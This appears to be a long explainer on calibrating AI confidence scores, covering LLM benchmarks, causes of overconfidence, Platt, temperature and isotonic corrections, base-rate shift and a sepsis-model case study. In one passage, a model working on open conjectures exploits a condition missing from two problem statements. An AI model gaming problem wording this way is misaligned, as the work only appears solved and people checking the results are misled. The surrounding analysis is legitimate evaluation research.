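| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
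| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The two leaders tie for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets more answers right, so even a constant confidence score would give it 0.143, and its own scores improve on that by 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 makes more mistakes, but its scores improve on a constant by 44%, so they are more useful for deciding which answers to check. GPT-5 Standard has the lowest ECE of the fifteen models, but the difference between 0.067 and 0.069 is well within run-to-run variation.

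The guessing baseline is also harder to beat than it looks, because blind guesses fail three times in four, which makes their outcomes easy to predict. A model that is right 67% of the time and reports 67% confidence on every question gets 0.220, which is worse than the guesser. Claude Opus 4.1 also does worse than the guesser, but its confidence scores are better than a constant, so they still have some value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are no better than a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's are much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's scores were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

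On the unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident. They stated 25% but picked the right option far more often than that.

The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, and got a lower ECE than any model, but one person's result is weak evidence about people in general. The test is small and in English, and nobody outside the project can inspect the questions. None of the tasks resembles reading a file and recommending a decision.

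### Hard questions and easy ones

A larger study of models from 2024 and 2025 shows why a single calibration figure for a model can mislead. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models. They preregistered the study, meaning they fixed their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

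Confidence was too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones. On reading questions from the SAT, the US college entrance exam, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 84% confident and 98% correct. On logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam, its confidence was almost the same, at 81%, but only 42% of its answers were correct. The nine-point average overconfidence therefore partly reflects the mix of questions, and a test with more easy questions would have shown less overconfidence.

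Because these question sets differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model must guess the age at which an American man or woman of a given age will die, and give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the true probability for any guess. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for a one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92.0%.

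Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy, so it changes too little with difficulty. If scores stay near 80% on every question, they will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. However, some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found clear signs of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the 4,188 responses without any such signs, but few of those came from these three models.

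They also dropped every question that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form, which cut the law school puzzles from 230 to 86. The accuracy figures therefore cover only the questions that every model answered in a usable form.

### Forecasts about unsolved problems

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which applies calculus to curved spaces. They told it to choose problems that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks, with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified the solutions, although a few of the proofs take some geometric facts as given.

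Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 of the 100 problems. Eight had already been solved before the model gave its scores, and three had no clear true-or-false statement. In the other two, the model had exploited a condition missing from the wording. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 conjectures.

| Score | Conjectures | Mean score | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
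| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 10.3% |

Read as probabilities, the scores implied about 54 solutions. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Giving every problem a score of 0.5 would have given a better Brier score of 0.25, and giving every problem 0.10 would have lowered it to about 0.093.

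The model's scores were better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chance of solving each one. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it scored at 0.75 or higher, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-scoring problems. But with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since five of the solutions came from two groups of linked problems.

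The model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the study doesn't show how often it would have solved those it rated lower. It also gave its scores before starting work, whereas reviewers normally see scores for finished outputs. A model that badly overestimates what it can prove may still score its finished proofs fairly accurately.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

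Language models seem to acquire much of their overconfidence late in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if multiplying all of a model's higher probabilities by a common factor (and rescaling the rest to fit) would lower the penalty, further training would make that change. Pretraining should therefore remove at least this broad kind of miscalibration.

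Calibration doesn't remove errors. A model can't infer a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Calibration gets worse with instruction tuning, the step that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this step, using the probabilities of the four answer options on MMLU. The average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193, while accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised the ECE further, to 0.220. These ECE figures cover all four options for each question, so they aren't comparable with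 an ECE for chosen answers only.

One proposed cause is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that the reward model picks up this bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which reward models favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct. Their own comparison of models before and after instruction tuning doesn't isolate this cause, because instruction tuning also includes other training, such as imitating example conversations.

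Another is the way benchmarks award points. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and nothing from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9 the deduction is nine points, and a model with probability q of being right expects

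$$q - 9(1-q)$$

points from answering. This is positive only if q is above 0.9.

This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it explains less about the model's stated confidence. A benchmark that counts only right answers ignores the confidence score, so it gives developers no reason to improve that score. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this matters. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics with a reward for correct answers only. Its accuracy on mathematics rose by five percentage points, but its ECE hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.32. On other subjects, its ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

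A further cause is models' bias towards their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each of the six models the same question and answer twice, once with the answer as the model's own earlier reply and once with it in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Percentage scores averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model. With verbal labels from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the average difference was 27 points.

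The same bias may have affected one of the tests by Michael and colleagues. They gave models ready-made answers, about half of them false, and told each model that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96%, though only 52% of the answers were correct. GPT-o3's averaged 54%. They did not run a version that attributed the answers to someone else, so the size of the bias in this test is unknown.

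This suggests presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a score. The remedy requires no training and reduced the ECE in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests. But they asked about all four options in turn, so three in four answers were wrong by design. In such a test, almost anything that lowers confidence in every answer will improve calibration. An office whose system is right 73% of the time would have to check whether the remedy still helps or only makes the system underconfident.

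### Correcting scores after the fact

An analyst can correct for the overconfidence without knowing its cause. The analyst collects outputs with known outcomes, uses them to work out the best corrected score for each raw score, and applies the same correction to new outputs. The model and its answers don't change. The three common methods differ mainly in the shape of the correction they allow.

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve. John Platt devised it in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw outputs aren't probabilities at all. For a system that already gives scores between 0 and 1, it works like this:

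1. Convert each raw score s to log-odds, x = ln(s/(1 − s)). A score of 0.90 becomes ln 9, or about 2.20.
2. Find the two numbers A and B that make the observed outcomes most probable under the formula below.
3. Use the formula to correct every new score.

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Ax + B)}}$$

A stretches or compresses the scores, and B shifts them all up or down. (A stated confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst must first cap it at something like 99%.)

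**Isotonic regression** corrects scores with a step function, which can take any shape as long as a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. The analyst sorts the outputs by raw score and calculates the share correct at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share correct than the one below it, the analyst merges the two and gives both their combined share. For the backwards system described earlier, isotonic regression would merge the scores of 0.72 and 0.88 and give every answer 0.80, so the corrected scores would not help in choosing which answers to check.

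**Temperature scaling** adjusts a model's probabilities by fitting only one number, the temperature T. A classifier or language model computes a raw value, called a logit, for each option, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by T before the conversion. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart.

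With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds to 1.47, which gives a score of 0.81. A score of 0.70 becomes 0.60, and 0.50 stays at 0.50. The ranking of the outputs does not change, so neither does the AUROC. In this two-option case, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with B = 0 and A = 1/T.

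The benefits office can try all three on its 1,000 checked claims. The best-fitting temperature is 1.11, and the best-fitting Platt curve has A = 1.14 and B = −0.39.

| Raw score | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| ECE (raw: 0.040) | | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0 |

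Temperature scaling makes the ECE slightly worse here because the office's system is overconfident in the middle of the scale and accurate at the top, and no single temperature can lower 0.70 to 0.60 without also lowering 0.90. Platt scaling does better because it has a second number to adjust, but its curve overshoots at the bottom of the scale, while isotonic regression fits exactly.

That perfect fit is partly misleading, because the correction was tested on the same claims used to fit it. The share of correct claims at a score of 0.55 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and isotonic regression reproduces any chance error in that share. It can easily fit noise when there are only a few hundred labelled outputs and many distinct scores, so a correction with one or two parameters is usually safer. The flexibility of isotonic regression becomes an advantage when there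 is plenty of data.

None of these methods adds much information. In ordinary use they keep the order of the scores or create ties, so a system that can't distinguish its good outputs from its bad ones still can't afterwards. For the 87 conjectures, a good correction would have turned scores of 0.50 to 0.90 into something like 0.05 to 0.40. The mathematicians would have known what to expect, but they would have had the same list in the same order.

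### A repair that changed no label

Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, tested temperature scaling on a public-sector task, using 4,781 Texas crash records in which the police narrative suggested that someone involved had dementia. The system sorts each crash into one of three categories: no injury, minor or moderate injury, and severe or fatal injury. It averages the probabilities from two models, one that uses the record's structured fields and one that uses the narrative. Because narratives often reveal the outcome ("transported to hospital"), the researchers masked such phrases. They used 3,346 records for training, 717 for validation and 718 for the final test.

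Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on the test records from 0.089 to 0.033 and the Brier score from 0.535 to 0.520. (With three categories, the Brier score is normally a sum over all of them, so these Brier scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) The repair didn't change any predicted labels, so the system was still right on 58% of the records and still recognised only 28 of the 73 severe or fatal crashes.

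The improvement is of limited help to someone reviewing the records. A prediction with a score of 0.60 is now correct about 60% of the time. But correct predictions had an average score of 0.622 and wrong ones 0.562, so the scores are still only a weak guide to which records to open. Gemma, a language model in the same study, gave better answers, recognising 46 of the 73 severe crashes, but its scores were much less reliable, with an ECE of 0.192.

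With three categories, temperature scaling can also change how records rank by confidence without changing their labels. Suppose one record has probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and another has 58%, 42% and almost zero. At temperature 2, the first record's top score falls to 46% and the second's to 54%. An office that reviews the least confident records first would then review these two in the opposite order.

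The result comes from a single random split of records from one state, so the test records resemble the records used to build the system about as closely as possible. Any correction tends to work better when the records are this similar.

### Training a model to give better scores

Developers can also reward calibration during training. Wang and colleagues examined several methods of this kind, including one called RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence c, and an automatic checker sets z to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

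$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A right answer with a confidence of 1 earns 1 point. A wrong answer costs a full point at a confidence of 1 but nothing at a confidence of 0. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

$$q^2 - (c - q)^2$$

As with the Brier score, the model scores best on average when it reports its actual confidence. The first term also grows with accuracy, so the model can't gain by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

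In practice, models struggle to learn from this reward because they start with a narrow range of scores. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three small open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a score below 0.5. A model learns only from the scores it produces, and the training signal for each score is proportional to how often the model produces it. These models therefore get little training signal for low scores, even when a low score would be right.

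Training with this reward therefore lowered the ECE mainly by moving answers between a few high confidence scores that the model often gave. The trained model's accuracy differed by 39% between two mathematics tests of different difficulty, but its average confidence differed by less than 10%, much like the hard-easy effect in models without this training.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before training with rewards begins. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer's target score is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.80 for a right answer and 0.30 for a wrong one, and the targets average 0.60, the model's success rate on that question. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target score. It learns scores from all of these answers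 but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics tests, the subject of its training, and eight tests in other subjects.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
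| Reward for correct answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Unlike the corrections above, this training improved the ranking as well as the calibration, because it changes how the model scores each answer. It did so without reducing accuracy. The gains carried over only partly to other subjects, and an ECE of 0.18 would still be a serious problem in a benefits office. CalibSFT without the rewards reduced the AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61. The evidence comes from small open models and questions whose answers a program can check. A reviewing office usually can't retrain a commercial model, so this kind of repair is mostly up to the developer.

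### What a repair needs

Every one of these repairs depends on labelled cases like those in use. Claude Sonnet 3.7 shows why. On true-or-false trivia questions it was 96% confident and 83% correct, so a correction fitted to those questions would lower its scores. On the SAT reading questions it was already underconfident by 14 points, and the same correction would make that worse. (The next section looks at what happens when the cases change after the repair.)

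The labels also have to be right, because the correction copies their errors. When officers in the earlier example could see the AI's recommendation, the apparent accuracy at a score of 0.55 rose from 50% to 60%. Isotonic regression fitted to these labels would raise the score from 0.55 to 0.60, making an already overconfident score more overconfident.

The correction is specific to how the scores were produced. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the request for a stated confidence can change the scores, and a new version of the model can change them too. An office has to check its corrected scores again whenever the supplier changes the model or the prompt.

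Finally, the office needs to test the correction on cases that weren't used to fit it. It could fit the correction on 700 of its 1,000 checked claims and test it on the other 300. About 90 of those 300 would have a score of 0.70, so the margin of error on their accuracy would be around ten percentage points, as large as the overconfidence the office was trying to correct. Rotating the test group until every claim has been used for testing makes better use of the same files, but a more precise estimate requires more full checks.

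## Why can a calibrated score mislead for some kinds of case?

Calibration is an average over a set of cases, so a score can be calibrated for the whole set and still be badly off for some of the cases in it. The benefits office tested 500 recommendations scored 0.90 and found that 450, or 90%, were right. Suppose that 400 of those claims came on typed forms and 100 on handwritten ones, which the software misreads more often.

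| Claims scored 0.90 | Number | Right | Share right | Score minus share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed | 400 | 384 | 96% | −6 points |
| Handwritten | 100 | 66 | 66% | +24 points |
| All | 500 | 450 | 90% | 0 |

The score is perfectly calibrated for the 500 claims taken together but miscalibrated for each group. When an officer sees 0.90 on a handwritten claim, the recommendation has about a one in three chance of being wrong, rather than the one in ten the score implies. Sampling error can't explain this difference, because the 95% margin of error on the handwritten figure is only about nine percentage points.

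The corrections in the previous section can't fix this because they give every claim scored 0.90 the same new score. If the office could score typed claims at 0.96 and handwritten ones at 0.66, the mean squared error in this band would fall by 0.0144, from 0.09 to 0.0756. That reduction is part of what Dey and colleagues call hidden information.

It isn't obvious which group an officer should use, though. A handwritten claim may also come from a self-employed person. The system might be right on 66% of handwritten claims, 85% of claims from the self-employed and 50% of the few that are both. A narrower group resembles the claim more closely but contains fewer past cases, so the system's accuracy on it is harder to estimate. The claim therefore has no single correct probability that the office could look up.

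The average also depends on the mix of cases. At another office, where half the claims scored 0.90 are handwritten, only 81% of those recommendations would be right, even though the software is the same. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers tested a system on and the cases people use it for.

### When a condition becomes rarer

A change in how common a condition is can distort every score at once. Take a medical system whose score is the probability that a patient has a certain condition (so it isn't the probability that a recommendation is right, as in the benefits office). The system is calibrated at a hospital where 20% of patients have the condition. A clinic where only 5% have it then installs the same system. A score of 0.80 converts as follows:

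1. Turn the score into odds: 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
2. Divide by the odds of the condition at the hospital, 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The result, 16, is the likelihood ratio. Evidence like this patient's is 16 times as common among people with the condition as among people without it.
3. Multiply by the odds at the clinic, 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526, which gives 0.842.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.842 / 1.842 = 0.46.

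With p for the original score, p′ for the corrected one, and π₀ and π for the old and new base rates (the share of patients with the condition), the general formula is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose 8% of people with the condition and 0.5% of people without it get a score of 0.80. Among 20,000 patients at the hospital, 4,000 have the condition, and 320 of them and 80 of the other 16,000 get that score. So 320 of the 400 patients with that score, or 80%, have the condition. Among 20,000 patients at the clinic, 1,000 have the condition, and 80 of them and 95 of the other 19,000 get that score. So 80 of the 175 patients with that score, or 46%, have the condition.

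At the clinic, a score of 0.95 means an 80% chance that the patient is ill, and a score of 0.50 means a 17% chance. Negative findings are safer there, because a score of 0.20 means a 95% chance that the patient is healthy, compared with 80% at the hospital. The AUROC is the same at both sites, so a supplier could report identical figures for them without alerting the clinic that the scores mean something different there.

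Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give an equivalent formula, which they say assumes that the evidence looks the same in every setting among people with the condition, and likewise among people without it. They consider this reasonable in many clinical settings, where an underlying condition produces the signs the system reads. The assumption would fail if the clinic saw patients earlier, when their signs were fainter. If the likelihood ratio behind the score were 8 at the clinic instead of 16, the right figure would be 0.30.

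Base rates do differ this much in practice. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the share of *E. coli* bacteria that the antibiotic ciprofloxacin could treat ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% between hospital units. The gap can also arise during development because, as Flores and colleagues note, developers often deliberately train medical models on a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than a clinic will see. If half the training cases had the condition and nobody corrected for this, a score of 0.80 would correspond to a probability of about 0.17 at the clinic.

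An analyst needs both base rates to use the formula. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) estimates the new rate from local patients with known outcomes. It adds the same constant to every score's log-odds, chosen so that the average corrected score equals the observed share of patients with the condition. For the clinic, the constant would be ln(4/19), or −1.56. If the outcome is an event within two years, the analyst must wait two years for the local labels.

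The old base rate can be just as hard to establish. For a trained classifier, it is the share of each category in the training data, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains, but a general-purpose language model that states "80%" has no documented equivalent. The same paper tests a method that estimates the new base rate from the model's outputs, without labels. If the model is miscalibrated, that estimate can stay wrong however many cases there are. The correction also can't raise the probability of an option the model put at exactly zero.

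An analyst should also check whether a changed base rate is the problem. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats it as one of several possible causes of miscalibration and tests whether the errors fit it. In the benefits office, a new law that raises the income limit could increase the share of valid claims, but it would also change the right decision for files that look the same as before, and the odds formula doesn't apply to that change.

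### Three kinds of data coverage

Data coverage means which populations, periods, languages and sources the data represent, and which are missing. Coverage of the training data limits the patterns a system can learn. Coverage of the test data determines the cases for which its accuracy and calibration figures hold. Evidence coverage applies to the single output under review. It includes which sources the system searched, up to what date and in which languages, and which pages it couldn't read.

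ARMD-Predict has gaps at all three points. It estimates whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection without waiting the 24 to 72 hours that laboratory results take. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained it on 7.5 million laboratory results from four US academic medical centres, so smaller hospitals elsewhere may have patients unlike those in the training data. They tested the main models on other patients from the same years. In 21 comparisons where they trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, the AUROC was about 0.04 lower on average, so the main figures probably somewhat overstate performance on future patients. The models also lack some evidence. One of the four centres had no records of vital signs, and the developers dropped them from every pooled model. A patient's temperature and blood pressure therefore can't affect those models' predictions, even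 at a hospital that records them.

A system can give a high score when evidence is missing because it often can't distinguish an event that never happened from one that nobody recorded. ARMD-Predict counts a patient's earlier resistant infections and antibiotic courses, and the count is zero if the record contains none. Someone treated for a resistant infection at a hospital that doesn't share its records therefore looks the same as someone who never had one. The developers also built in a sensible rule that more past resistance or antibiotic use can never raise the predicted chance that a drug will work. When records are missing, the lower counts can therefore only raise that chance or leave it unchanged.

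A confidence score can mislead when the system hasn't read all the relevant evidence. Suppose a benefits office's software can't read three pages of a bank statement and skips them. The remaining pages agree with the application form, and claims whose documents agree usually get a high score. If the skipped pages show wages from a second job, reading them would have lowered the score. Similarly, a system that searches only English-language sources up to June might report to a government analyst, with a confidence of 0.90, that no country has banned a certain pesticide. A ban published only in Portuguese, or after June, could not have lowered that score.

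A score can account for missing evidence if the test files were incomplete in the same way. If the office tested the system on many claims with unreadable bank statements, a calibrated score would reflect how often such pages change the decision. If it tested only complete files, the tests don't show how often a score of 0.90 is correct for claims like this one.

### Discounting a score for missing evidence

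Some developers lower the score themselves when the evidence is incomplete. *FacilityAudit-Agent* (Shao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads astronomy papers and rates how much each depends on a given telescope, from L0 (irrelevant) to L5 (the only source of data for the main conclusions). Librarians then review the uncertain cases. The stakes there are low, but the same method could be used on benefit files.

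A language model collects passages and answers five questions, such as whether the paper uses the telescope's data and whether its main conclusions depend on them. Fixed rules turn the answers into six probabilities that sum to one. The system then multiplies each probability by a coverage factor between 0 and 1. This factor is the geometric mean of several checks, including whether the full text was available, whether the quotations match the paper and whether the model read the relevant sections. One check near zero therefore pulls the whole factor down.

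Suppose a paper gets a probability of 0.80 for L4 (a major contribution alongside other telescopes), with a coverage factor of 0.70. The discounted score is 0.56. If the factor is the same for every level, the six scores sum to 0.70, and the system records the remaining 0.30 as "unknown".

The 0.56 may no longer be a probability. The paper belongs to one of the six levels however much of it the model read, so "unknown" isn't a seventh possible outcome. More charitably, 0.56 could be the product of the chance that the model read enough (0.70) and its accuracy when it did (0.80). It would then be a minimum for overall accuracy, because the model can also be right on thin evidence. If it were right half the time in such cases, its overall accuracy would be 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.71. But even this reading is unproven, because the 0.70 comes from a formula, not from a count of past errors.

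Shao and colleagues call the number an evidence score, suitable for ranking and triage, unless someone separately fits it to known outcomes. They set aside 28,163 labelled cases for a temperature correction but report no calibration error, so readers can't tell from the results how often an answer scored 0.56 is right. The discount still seems useful for choosing a level. The full system was right on 89.1% of 39,358 test cases, compared with 84.9% for a version that used the language model's own choice without the discounted scores.

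A benefits office could turn a discounted score back into a probability by fitting one of the corrections from the previous section to claims with incomplete files. Until then, it would be safer to show the officer the score and the list of unread pages separately. A single score of 0.56 could mean a doubtful case with complete evidence or a clear-looking case with half the file missing, and the officer would need to handle them differently.

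### A sepsis score in five health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of patient-record software, released a model that calculates a sepsis score for hospital patients every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

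In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
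| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 12% |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5% |

Wong and colleagues judged the model's discrimination (AUROC 0.63) and calibration to be poor. An alert raised the probability that a patient had sepsis only from 7% to 12%, and the model missed two thirds of the cases. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

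Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the difference came from what counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores calculated after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. A hospital could not have known from the reported range alone how Epic had defined sepsis.

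The model's performance also depended on the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 in later tests of the same model. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

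Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Such retraining is the most direct remedy for distribution shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the retrained versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new version performed better than the old one at all four. The last row of the table is calculated from their sensitivity and specificity figures.

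| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis | 3.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. The base-rate formula can't account for the differences between the sites, because it works only if the same evidence is equally informative everywhere. An alert is about four times as informative at MetroHealth as in Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients have on arrival than infections that develop in hospital, which are more common at specialist centres.

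The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. Its figures therefore exclude 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan.

Staff at these hospitals could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study then used to identify sepsis. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, avoided this by running its locally trained version silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 didn't mean a 60% risk. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis and the ECE was 0.05, which is worse than the 0.029 that a system would get by giving every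 patient a score of zero.

The score also had a lower AUROC among patients admitted from the emergency department, at 0.75 compared with 0.89 overall. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, compared with 10% of those admitted from the emergency department. A ward doctor who relied on the overall figure would overestimate how well the score separates patients on the ward. The AUROC also varied with the definition of sepsis, and the same scores had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions.

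### Calibrating within many groups

Multicalibration aims to make scores calibrated within every group on a list, including overlapping groups, and not only overall. A typical procedure compares each group's scores with its accuracy at each score level. If the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, the procedure shifts the group's scores at that level by the gap. It then checks every group again, because correcting one group can make another less calibrated. Each large enough correction lowers the squared error, so the process eventually stops.

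For the 500 claims, the procedure would change the score to 0.66 for the handwritten ones and 0.96 for the typed ones. The new scores would also stay calibrated if the mix changed. An office with twice as many handwritten claims would see 0.66 twice as often, and that score would still be accurate provided the system reads handwriting equally well there.

But someone has to identify the groups and record which ones each claim belongs to. If nobody notes whether a form is handwritten, the procedure can't correct for it. The procedure also needs many checked cases. To estimate an accuracy of about 66% to within five percentage points, the office would need around 345 handwritten claims at that one score level, and ten yes-or-no characteristics create 1,024 possible combinations. Even with enough cases, each corrected score is an average within its groups, so claims with legible handwriting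 would now get a score that is too low.

### Prediction sets and their average guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, designed to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The benefits office could apply it to its 1,000 checked claims as follows:

1. For each claim, note the probability the system gave to the decision that turned out to be right. If it recommended "grant" at 0.70 and refusal was right, that is 0.30.
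2. Find the highest cut-off that at least 90% of these probabilities reach (with a small adjustment for sample size). Here it is 0.30.
3. For a new claim, list every decision with a probability of 0.30 or more.

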